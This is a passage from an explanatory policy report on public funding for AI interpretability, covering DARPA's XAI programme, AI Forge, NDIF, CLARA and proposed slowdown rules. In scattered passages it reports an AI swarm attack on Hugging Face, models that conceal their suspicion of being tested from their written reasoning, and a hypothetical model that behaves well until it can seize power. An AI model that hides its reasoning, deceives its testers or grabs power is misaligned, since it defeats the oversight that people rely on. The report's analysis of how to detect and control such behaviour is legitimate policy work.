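But METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, where a computer can easily score the result. Interpretability has fewer such tasks, since nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an answer against. Researchers would also have to trust the AI that did the work. Public money for better tests of interpretability tools might have an unusually large effect, because it would give automated researchers a measurable goal.

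Slow public grants are less useful if advanced AI arrives soon. Kraprayoon warns that traditional bureaucratic processes could keep federal efforts permanently behind advances in AI. If an agency takes a year to choose grantees and they take three years to report, a programme that Congress funds in 2027 will produce results in 2031. The AI Futures Project forecasts that the systems the programme was supposed to help control will arrive years before then.

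A grant that must produce results by 2028 should probably go to people who already have the skills and access needed to improve methods in use today, such as linear probes. Longer grants for basic research still make sense in case the forecasters are wrong or somebody slows AI down.

### Buying more time

In 2025 Amodei wrote that AI was so valuable that he doubted even companies in democratic countries could slow down to address its risks. He thought a slowdown would become "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

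By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown himself. Ordinary evidence about AI behaviour had changed his mind before the "smoking gun" from interpretability arrived. He gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

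The change matters for the race argument because Amodei now wants to slow AI development as well as speed up interpretability. He thinks a slowdown would have done little good in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believes today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the work he hopes they would do in that time.

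At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including models that they use only internally.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
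- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of models above certain levels of capability if their safeguards were not good enough.

None of the five is public money for research, though some would need it. A regulator must have some way to tell whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and Amodei writes that control over a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". But to enforce a waiting period, an official only has to check when the company began to use the model, so rules of this kind could come into force before interpretability is reliable.

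Anthropic has begun with a 14-day waiting period and has postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. A public grant programme would struggle to put that many experienced people to work as quickly.

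The waiting period may gain much less time than the year or two that Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest model, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

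In the timing illustration, four extra months would not be enough if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive after three years. If it would otherwise arrive after five years, the extra months would raise the chance that explainability is ready in time from 33% to 43% with public funding, and from 0% to 7% without it.

A full extra year would help more, especially if combined with research money. The chances of being ready are as follows, again taking arrival after five years as the baseline.

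| | No delay | One extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Without public funding | 0% | 20% |
| With public funding | 33% | 60% |

Together the two policies add 60 percentage points, which is more than the 53 obtained by summing their separate effects. Each makes the other more valuable, because a slowdown gives the research longer to finish and the research gives developers something useful to do with the time. On these invented figures, a government that could choose only one policy should fund the research. If the deadline were three years away, the funding would be worthless unless the government first secured a delay of at least nine months.

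Others want to go much further than Amodei. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Olle Häggström compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who need to stop, not just slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

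Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or of how Amodei would find out that it wasn't. Better interpretability could help settle this dispute by providing evidence about whether training is producing safe models. But someone who thinks catastrophe is close will want to stop first and do the research afterwards.

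Governments could also protect the explanations that AI systems already provide. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS suggest that the US and China might agree to preserve features that make current AI fairly easy to control, such as written reasoning in human language. Without such an agreement, developers could change how models reason and lose this source of warnings. The agreement would require little new research, but each country would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

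### Spending when regulation is blocked

Research funding is politically easier than regulation because fewer people oppose it. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, March 2025) argued that the public was paying too little attention to AI for strong safety laws to pass, so governments should spend much more on alignment research in the meantime. Fox used "alignment" broadly, for anything that gives society more control over powerful AI.

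Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on such research. Eleven countries had set up AI safety institutes or promised to, and if each added 1% of its government research budget to a common fund, global spending would rise almost tenfold. Countries without frontier models of their own could take part, perhaps in return for access to other countries' models. Fox accepted that the problem might be unsolvable, but policymakers would learn something they needed to know even from a serious attempt that failed.

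This last argument is good, but only if the attempt is large and competent enough for its failure to be informative. If a few small grants achieved nothing, policymakers would not know whether the problem was too hard or the effort too weak. The argument from low spending is also weaker than it was, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over twice as much in 2026 as Fox's 2025 figure for worldwide spending.

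One risk is that politicians will fund research instead of regulating, since a grant programme lets them show concern about AI without imposing costs on any company. This is more troubling because, by Fox's own account, AI companies have reason to make themselves indispensable to the economy and the armed forces while attention is low, so that governments will find it harder to restrain them later. A government that only funds research during this period may end up understanding AI better but having less power over the companies that build it.

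US policy since 2025 fits this pattern. The AI Action Plan supported interpretability research, but also proposed that some federal AI money for states might depend on how favourable their regulations were. Cara Labrador of IAPS objected that limits on state rules should come with new federal legislation. The research programme, AI Forge, launched in June 2026, but the legislation did not go ahead. When AI leaders called for a slowdown that September, President Trump dismissed the idea and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

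This doesn't show that the research money replaced regulation. The administration opposed strict rules anyway, so otherwise there might have been neither research funding nor regulation. The money replaced regulation only if some legislators who would have voted for a rule settled for a grant instead, and there is no clear evidence that any did. A funding programme can also help prepare for later rules. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill announced in September, would ask NIST to develop ways to discover and control AI agents, and NIST would then give organisations guidelines for tracking and monitoring them.

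Regulation also looks more politically feasible than it did when Fox was writing. Members of both parties have backed the Frontier Act, which would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most advanced systems. US legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could push a bill through, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The White House may still resist, but advocates who ask only for research money in 2027 may be asking for less than Congress is willing to give.

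Public spending is also not always quicker than a new law. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The comparison applies to large new research budgets as well as new laws, because Congress has to approve both.

Governments can provide smaller sums faster. Kraprayoon thinks agencies could use their existing powers to shift 5% to 10% of their current AI research money to security and assurance. Agencies have no existing power to make every developer wait before using a new model. Anthropic can adopt a waiting period on its own, but only a law or an agreement would require its competitors to do the same.

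## What did DARPA's first explainable AI programme achieve?

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run one large programme on explainable AI, and its timetable shows how slow government-funded research in this field can be. It conceived the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015 and called for proposals in August 2016. Researchers started in May 2017 and finished in 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software. If a government issued a similar call today and kept to the same schedule, the work would end in the second half of 2031.

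The programme was meant to help people use AI, not to prevent a catastrophe. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA said it wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. Its examples were an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity and an operator who has to decide which missions to give an autonomous aircraft. In *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), DARPA told Congress that soldiers and their leaders would not feel confident enough to use AI systems that could not explain themselves.

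### Money and teams

According to its budget papers, DARPA budgeted $17.4 million for the programme in fiscal 2018 and $18.8 million in fiscal 2019, and requested $26.1 million for fiscal 2020. The $62.3 million total excludes the programme's first few months and final year. Over the same three years, DARPA budgeted $58.8 million under a separate line for Assured Autonomy, a programme to guarantee that autonomous systems which learn would stay safe.

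David Gunning, the programme's manager, told prospective bidders to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each costing between $800,000 and $2 million a year (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). DARPA chose 11 teams. The company Charles River Analytics, which led one of them, said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million, or nearly $2 million a year, near the top of that range. Its partners included Brown University and the University of Massachusetts.

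Each development team had to build an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations. DARPA wanted experts in machine learning and interface design to work together from the start, because it thought breakthroughs would come from combining the two fields. Five teams worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both.

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. It reviewed what philosophers and psychologists knew about good explanations and advised the other teams on how to test their own explanations. One of its members, Shane Mueller, received $808,450 over four years, according to Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017).

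### The trade-off between accuracy and explainability

DARPA assumed that the most accurate kinds of AI were usually the hardest to explain. Gunning's slides for bidders showed this as a graph, with deep learning (neural networks with many layers) at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees (which reach an answer through a series of simple questions) at the less accurate but easier to explain end. He labelled the graph "notional", so it illustrated the assumption rather than reporting measurements.

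In 2016 DARPA wrote that there "is" an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, but in 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be" one. The readable loan model described earlier is a good reason for caution about assuming such a tension, although the assumption is more plausible for photographs or raw text than for credit records.

DARPA hoped to ease the trade-off by finding methods that were easier to explain without being much less accurate. It also wanted to give developers a choice, since some might accept a few more errors in return for a clearer model. The Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) still described the goal in these terms after the research had ended.

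A less accurate model can produce better decisions if people can see where it goes wrong. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 items that a model has classified (the figures are invented). An opaque model gets 50 wrong, and the analyst catches 5, leaving 45 errors. A readable model gets 80 wrong, but its explanations help the analyst catch 40, leaving 40. The advantage disappears if the explanations also lead the analyst to overrule the model on 10 items it had right. Researchers have to test the person and the model together to find out which happens.

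### How the teams produced explanations

Some teams modified neural networks or added to them. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons to things people can recognise, so that its system could list two wheels and handlebars as its reasons for identifying an object as a bicycle. Charles River's team experimented on trained networks by adding or removing a concept and measuring how the output changed. The team used the results to build a causal model, which it turned into a story for the user.

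Other teams used models that are easier to follow in the first place. The team at the University of Texas at Dallas, for example, worked on a family of models based on logic and probability, and let users correct the model or add their own knowledge.

DARPA also invited methods that treat the model as a black box. Its example was LIME, a 2016 technique that makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple approximation to the results. Rutgers University instead explained a decision by choosing the most helpful examples. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) illustrated this with a system that judged a face to be angry and showed the user similar and dissimilar faces.

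Some of the methods DARPA suggested could easily have produced unfaithful explanations. One was to train a second network to explain the first network's decisions without identifying which features the first had used. Gunning's 2017 slides included an explanation like this, which identified a woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. That describes the bird well, but the first network might have recognised it by the tree trunk behind it. DARPA even suggested using story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning plausibly. This might satisfy an analyst, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model was deceiving its developers.

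### How DARPA tested them

The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the programme, and David Aha led this work. For the first round of tests, in autumn 2018, the plan was to compare four conditions:

- the team's system with its explanations
- the same system with no explanations
- the same system with only part of each explanation
- a leading system of the ordinary kind, which could not explain itself.

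Comparing the first two would show what the explanations added. Comparing the team's system with the ordinary one would show whether the team had given up accuracy to get the explanations.

The evaluators wanted to know whether users liked the explanations, understood the system well enough to predict what it would do, did their own task better, and knew when not to trust the system. This was a demanding standard for 2016. An explanation that only made people trust the system more would fail the last test if the system was wrong.

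None of these measures tested faithfulness directly. In Gunning and Aha's list, users only rate the accuracy of an explanation, and they can't see inside the system to check it. Asking them to predict the system's behaviour is a better test, since a false explanation will often lead to false predictions. But a plausible false explanation might still lead users to predict ordinary cases well and get a rare one wrong.

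Parts of the original plan seem to have become less ambitious. DARPA wanted the teams to spend 18 months on problems of their own choice and then 30 months on common problems set by the evaluator, so that it could compare their methods. In its March 2019 budget papers, DARPA still said the government would choose the problems, but in an article that summer, Gunning and Aha wrote that the teams and the evaluator would both help select them.

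DARPA had also asked the psychology team for a computer model that could predict how well an explanation would work, which would have let developers screen their ideas before recruiting people to try them. The schedule in the 2019 article refers only to a "theoretical model", although the budget papers still described a computational one.

Gunning and Aha reported encouraging early results. SRI International, a research institute, found that showing people the evidence behind an answer about an image substantially improved their performance. Rutgers found that well-chosen examples helped people reason about a model's decisions on unfamiliar images and judge when to trust it on familiar ones. Gunning and Aha give no sample sizes or effect sizes for these studies, and they ran the programme and its evaluation, so this is fairly weak evidence of success.

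### One project from start to finish

Oregon State University's team wanted to help people decide when to let an AI act on their behalf. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the work developed. It appeared in *Applied AI Letters*, which also published a retrospective on the whole programme by Gunning and three colleagues.

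The team began with a simple computer game in which an AI controlled a tank surrounded by four areas and had to choose which to attack. It recruited 124 people with no training in AI and divided them into four groups. One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affected the AI's choice. A third saw bars showing the rewards the AI predicted for each option, and the fourth saw both.

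The bars work by splitting up a prediction. An AI of this kind estimates the total future reward from each possible action and normally picks the action with the highest total:

expected reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ

Each r is the expected reward of one type, such as points gained for destroying an enemy or lost through damage to the tank. The bars show each r separately, so a user can see that the AI is attacking a well-defended area because it predicts that the gains will exceed the damage. The bars don't show why it predicts those gains.

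Each person watched the AI make 14 decisions over a two-hour session. They predicted each decision, then saw what the AI did and any explanation their group received. At the end they wrote down how they thought the AI worked. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw none. The reward bars helped people predict the AI's next move more than the saliency maps did, but success varied greatly from one decision to the next in every group. The study found no evidence that any group improved with practice.

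Dodge and colleagues wondered whether people struggled to form a clear picture of the AI because it lacked a coherent model of its own world. They therefore built a second AI for a game based on *StarCraft II*, which predicted how the game would develop after each possible move and compared the outcomes, much as a chess program does. Its explanation was a diagram of these predicted futures. The full diagram contained everything the AI had compared but was too large for anyone to follow, so the team had to design a way of showing it in parts.

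In the next study, 11 students saw explanations that looked ahead in this way and 11 saw explanations that did not. The researchers counted how often the students drew on an explanation when they commented on the AI's reasoning.

| Type of statement | Without looking ahead | With looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a flaw | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

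The students who could clearly see the AI's predictions made more use of the explanations. But the study was small, and the count doesn't show how many of the statements were correct.

The team noticed another problem while watching these students. People had to understand the AI and invent a method for studying it at the same time. The US Army had faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when it developed the after-action review, a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. Dodge and colleagues adapted the review for AI. In an early version, people predicted the next three rounds of the game and then watched them. Afterwards, they described what had happened, studied the explanation and suggested how the AI could have done better.

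The final experiment tested this procedure. All participants saw the same explanations and looked for flaws in the AI's reasoning, but only some followed the procedure. They reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found a larger share of the ten known flaws, and more of their reports were correct, so they weren't just guessing more often. The flaws had arisen naturally, which makes the task more realistic than a search for planted ones.

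This is the programme's clearest success among the published results described here. Both groups had the explanations, so the gain came from the procedure, but the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with the procedure alone. It does suggest that funding training in how to investigate a model could be as useful to inspectors as funding another tool. AuditBench supports this, since its AI investigator once had the right clue but asked the wrong questions.

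The project also suggests that no single kind of explanation will suit every user and situation. Charles River's team similarly gives as its first lesson that researchers have to tailor explanations closely to the situation (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). That makes it harder for a government to fund one general tool for every agency.

### What carried over

The programme's final product was a library of software tools, which DARPA had promised from the start in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In its call for proposals, DARPA favoured open-source code, which is a public good.

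Some of the methods the teams worked with have lasted. Grad-CAM, which Gunning's 2017 slides list among Raytheon BBN's techniques, produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most increased a network's score for a particular answer. Researchers still use it widely on image models. The same slides include network dissection, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that measures how well individual neurons match concepts people recognise. David Bau, who led that work, now directs the National Deep Inference Fabric.

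DARPA can't take all the credit for these methods, because several of the best-known ones existed before the teams started work. Grad-CAM first appeared in 2016, Gunning and Aha trace the matching of neurons to concepts to a 2015 paper, and DARPA's call for proposals used LIME as an example. The programme probably helped researchers develop and test such ideas, but it's hard to estimate how much they would have achieved without it.

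Later tests have also raised doubts about how much popular explanation methods help people at work. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment with professional fraud analysts and real online purchases. The analysts saw either a model's prediction alone or the prediction with an explanation from LIME or one of two similar tools, SHAP and Tree Interpreter. None of the explanations improved their decisions. This is a reason not to assume that a method which helps students understand a game will help professionals do their jobs, although it isn't evidence about the programme's own tools, because DARPA's teams did not produce these three.

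The step from game-playing agents to today's language models is larger still. The tank in Oregon State's first game had a known score to maximise and could attack only four areas, so a person guessing at random would predict its choice a quarter of the time. A language model can write almost anything, and nobody can list its goals in advance. A heat map may show which words in a prompt mattered to an answer, but it won't show whether the model was planning to mislead the reader.

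DARPA's call for proposals also aimed the programme at end users, the people who depend on a system's decisions. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe would mainly want to help developers and independent inspectors, who can examine a model before anyone relies on it. DARPA's choice made sense for a military agency that wanted soldiers to use AI well, but it limits what the results can contribute to inspecting frontier models.

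The programme's teams also had little reason to worry that a system might be hiding something. An AI that attacks the wrong part of a game board gains nothing by concealing its mistake. But some of today's models suspect when they are being tested and leave that suspicion out of their written reasoning. To use explanations as a defence against such a model, researchers would have to test the explanations on systems trying to defeat them, and user studies like those DARPA funded don't do this.

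DARPA's approach to testing has held up better than its systems. Karvonen and colleagues used much the same standard in 2026, when they found that interpretability tools did not improve an AI investigator's predictions. A survey of whether the investigator found the explanations clear would probably have missed that. DARPA is now funding interpretability research again through AI Forge. If it again compares people who have an explanation with people who don't, it should add a third group with a simpler tool, such as an ordinary linear probe, because a new method may be better than no explanation but worse than the simpler tool.

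## How does the United States fund this research now?

AI Forge, DARPA's new programme, began as one recommendation in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 to keep the United States ahead in AI. The White House acknowledged that technologists often can't explain why a language model produced a specific output. This makes AI hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy, has three recommendations on the subject:

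- DARPA should launch a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI, the centre for AI standards at NIST.
- The next national AI research plan should make those three subjects priorities.
- Federal agencies and universities should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

The recommendation on the research plan is close to what the Federation of American Scientists wants, but it also prioritizes two subjects besides interpretability. None of the three came with a budget.

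### From the plan to a programme

In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop where eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other officials agreed on the problems that a new research programme should tackle. DARPA launched the programme on 1 June and released the resulting guide for applicants, *AI Forge*. It sets out 15 challenges, five each for interpretability, robustness and control (getting AI to reliably do what people intend).

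DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, wrote in the conference slides *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026) that "the market will not solve this organically."

This is the public-good argument applied to defence, and it is stronger for some of the challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need an AI agent that can work with secret and public files without leaking one into the other. But Anthropic already looks for the causes of its models' behaviour, and Goodfire's investors are paying for similar work, so DARPA could easily fund research on that subject that companies would have done anyway.

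The companies at the workshop knew what they were already working on, so their input should help DARPA avoid duplicating it. But they had a chance to steer public money towards problems they would like someone else to solve. DARPA's description of the workshop mentions no universities, although universities will do the research.

On the day of the launch, DARPA also issued *AI Forge Program* (2026), which gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. The agency received nearly 130 responses.

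### How a university gets the money

A nonprofit called Riverside Research administers AI Forge. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, describes the process in *About AI Forge*. Riverside Research sends out a call for proposals, and a university replies with an abstract of up to five pages on one of the challenges. A governing council led by DARPA and NSF invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a pitch day, then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The team has 12 months to do the work and demonstrates its results to the council at the end.

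Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, across all subjects. This keeps the reviewers' work manageable, since the 129 institutions that had joined by late August could submit at most 129 abstracts. But it severely limits universities with several strong groups. If the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has one excellent idea about interpretability and another about robustness, it has to drop one or hold it for the next call, about six months later. Its researchers can also join another university's team, which doesn't count against the limit.

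In June, DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, but it capped first-cycle budgets at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. Teams estimate cloud computing separately, so a project may be worth more than the cap. Assuming overhead is 50% of direct costs, a $1.5 million budget leaves $1 million for direct costs, enough for about six researchers at $150,000 each.

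That is a respectable team for a year. DARPA paid the teams in its first explainable AI programme at a similar yearly rate, but for four years. One-year projects make more sense if powerful AI may arrive by 2028. They also let the council stop funding an approach that isn't working. But they are much less suitable for training researchers, because a university can't responsibly admit a doctoral student with only one year of funding.

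Companies contribute computing power and credits for using their models. In return, Marge's slides offer them early software, a pool of talent and help with security clearances for their facilities. DARPA also tells them they can build "national security credibility" and help shape how the government verifies AI.

It is unclear how much the companies will let researchers see. DARPA promises "access to frontier-scale compute and models", but ordinary credits only let a researcher send prompts to a model and read its answers. That is enough for some of the challenges, but a team that wants to trace causes inside a frontier model also needs its activations. Without them, the team would have to use the cloud computers to study an open model.

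AI Forge expects teams to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the software, including for profit. This is an advantage over leaving the research to companies. In the earlier example of a company that kept its method secret, most of the value of a grant came from publication.

Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. A researcher on an H-1B work visa can still serve as technical lead, which is less strict than DARPA's original plan to restrict all key researchers. But every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit extra forms and get approval before the pitch stage. These rules may make sense for defence research, but they are harder to justify for work that the teams will publish for anyone to use. They also reduce the number of experienced supervisors available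 in a field that already has too few.

### The first five interpretability challenges

DARPA wants what it calls "operational interpretability", meaning methods that people can use during a mission and that researchers have tested on realistic tasks.

The challenge closest to mechanistic interpretability is to scale up causal methods. DARPA complains that many current methods show only that a feature mattered. It wants to know which internal mechanism causes a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. Suppose a model labels a vehicle in a desert as a military truck while a feature for sand is active. Researchers could weaken the feature and see whether the label changes. If it does, they should be able to predict that the model will mislabel a delivery van on a beach. Passing that test would be a clear advance, since the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested hardly ever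 connected a cause to its effect.

In another challenge, DARPA asks researchers to find the causes of failures that emerge only after a long series of steps, without looking inside the model. An investigator could rerun the task with one earlier step changed and see whether the agent still fails. Testing every step of a 200-step task this way would take at least 200 reruns. If two steps together caused the failure, there would be 19,900 pairs to check. DARPA therefore wants tools that monitor the agent throughout and keep records that investigators can verify. Such records would have been useful after the attack on Hugging Face.

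DARPA also wants software that automatically generates explanations for different kinds of user, and for images and sound as well as text. It warns against "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, and asks for continuous checks on the explanations. In 2016 the agency suggested using story generation to make a system's reasoning sound plausible. It now warns that plausible stories can deceive people, which is a considerable improvement.

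Another challenge is to explain why an agent took a whole sequence of actions, including how it formed its goals, made plans, used tools and updated its memory. When a monitor flags something odd, DARPA wants interpretability tools to suggest causes that researchers can test. For example, the tools might detect the "fingerprint" of a particular training process. Anthropic did something similar by hand when it traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian answers to badly translated training data.

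The last of the five is about checking scientific results from AI systems that know more than the people checking them. This relates only loosely to interpretability. If a computer has verified every step of a proof, the proof is correct whatever happened inside the model that found it. Other results are harder to check, such as a proposed experiment or a judgement about which line of research is most promising. DARPA wants better ways to combine the opinions of experts and automated judges, and ways to test whether the judges are reliable. DARPA includes AI research among the fields where this matters, so the work could help people supervise AI systems that design their successors.

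DARPA's definition of interpretability is therefore broad. Only the causal challenge is mainly about a model's internals, and the challenge on long failures rules out looking at them. This breadth may be reasonable, because the most successful tools in AuditBench needed no access to internals. But the money under this heading may not all go to mechanistic interpretability.

### The second cycle

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives the new list, which is shorter and adds a fourth subject, assurance. Assurance covers checking an AI system's results and justifying continued trust in it.

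| Subject | Challenges in the first cycle | Challenges in the second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | none | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

Interpretability's share of the challenges has fallen from a third to less than a quarter, but the drop is less serious than it looks. The challenge on scientific results has moved to assurance, where it fits better, and the two remaining interpretability challenges are broad enough to include much of the earlier work. One is to predict emerging failures early enough to act, and the other is to establish what caused a failure and how to correct it.

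The first list mostly named kinds of method, such as causal or automated interpretability. The second names what the user should get from them: a warning beforehand, or a diagnosis and a repair afterwards. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made much the same change when it began to judge methods by practical results. The new list should help the council compare proposals fairly, because it can judge a simple linear probe and an elaborate circuit diagram by which gives the better warning.

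The change has a drawback for anyone worried about deceptive models, because a model that behaves perfectly until it has a chance to seize power may show no emerging failure to predict. Researchers could argue that a hidden goal is itself an early sign of failure, but mission-focused reviewers might prefer a project on more ordinary faults. The new list also leaves less room for basic research with no obvious use.

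The control strand has moved closer to concerns about catastrophic AI risk. It now has a challenge on controlling autonomous research and experimentation, and its guiding question is whether people can keep "effective authority over agents" as AI becomes more capable.

### No sign yet of the first awards

The first cycle had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. At that time, the programme's website listed no active projects or published results. No award appears to have been publicly announced since then. On 25 November, the website still said that a schedule for the next round would be posted on 23 October, but there was no schedule on the site.

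The council may have chosen winners without announcing them, since Riverside Research still has to negotiate the contracts. In June, DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed such a subcontract within 30 days, so it evidently expected delays at this step.

AI Forge isn't slow for government research. DARPA's earlier programme took nine months from its call for proposals to the start of work, and AI Forge will match that if its first projects begin by March 2027. Those projects would finish by March 2028, almost three years after the White House recommended the programme. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably exist by then, and the first AI Forge teams will have had no chance to influence how developers built it.

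### The National Deep Inference Fabric

During the Biden administration, NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), David Bau's system for studying large models remotely. According to EIN Presswire's *New NSF grant targets large language models and generative AI*, NSF funded it because language models often have more than 100 billion parameters and most academics lack the computers to run them.

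At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes of memory just to load. Ten laboratories with their own copies would need 2,000 gigabytes, and the copies would often sit idle. With NDIF, the ten can share one copy that is always loaded.

Sharing is difficult because every researcher wants to do something different to the model. The solution, which Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe, is to separate writing an experiment from running it. Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the test in which changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the next line of a poem. The steps might be:

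1. Run the model on the first line.
2. Take the activation at the end of that line from one particular layer.
3. Add a list of numbers that represents the difference between a rabbit and a mouse.
4. Let the model continue and return the words it writes.

The researcher writes these steps in NNsight, a free extension to PyTorch, the software that most researchers already use to build neural networks. Before running the steps, NNsight turns them into an "intervention graph", a plan that records each operation and which others it depends on. NDIF receives the plan, inserts the operations at the right points as the model runs, and sends back the results. The researcher can first try the same code on a small model on their own computer.

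NDIF points out that commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't allow this kind of experiment. The grant has produced the NNsight software and a working service that researchers can use for free. A conference abstract, *NDIF*, explains that the service was worth building because most studies of this kind had used small models, since researchers couldn't afford to run larger ones. It is hard to say how many discoveries the service has made possible. The team asks users to report their publications, but a list of papers wouldn't show which studies would have happened anyway on other computers.

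Even so, this is probably the clearest US example of a public grant paying for something that companies had little reason to provide. A company that sells access to its models gains little from letting academics study their internals, and may expose secrets. The main limitation is still that researchers lack access to closed models.

### Explaining AI through logic

In February 2026 DARPA launched CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), which aims to build AI that people can follow from the start. DARPA thinks that companies usually add logical reasoning software to a language model, and that this provides only weak assurance (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). CLARA's researchers are supposed to integrate the two much more closely.

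Automated reasoning software derives conclusions from facts and rules in steps that anyone can check. For example, an army might use a neural network to analyze photographs of a bridge, and a set of rules to decide whether a convoy can cross. The network classifies the bridge as steel, undamaged and able to carry 40 tonnes. The rules allow any convoy below the limit to cross an undamaged bridge. If the system approves a convoy of 30 tonnes, its proof is a complete and faithful account of how it got from the three facts to the decision.

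But the proof doesn't explain how the network got the facts. If the network is right about each fact 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). In the remaining cases, the system may produce a valid proof from a false premise. Closer integration, such as training the network to respect the rules, might reduce these errors, but it won't make the network's reasoning readable.

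A related defence grant pays for the mathematics behind this approach. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a Rutgers-led project that will receive $7.5 million over five years to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning. This is $1.5 million a year, the same as one AI Forge project at the cap, but for five times as long. Rutgers shares the money with four other universities. Soheil Feizi, a researcher on the project at the University of Maryland, hopes the work will help AI explain how it reaches its conclusions as well as what it predicts.

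Both projects build on the idea of inherently interpretable models, like the readable loan model. They could be valuable wherever people can write down the important rules. It's much less clear how they would help with an existing frontier model, whose developers can't write down rules for everything it has learned. They might be most useful as a guard that blocks any action a language model proposes unless the guard can prove the action is within set limits. As with other formal verification, this would work only for limits that people can express in logic.

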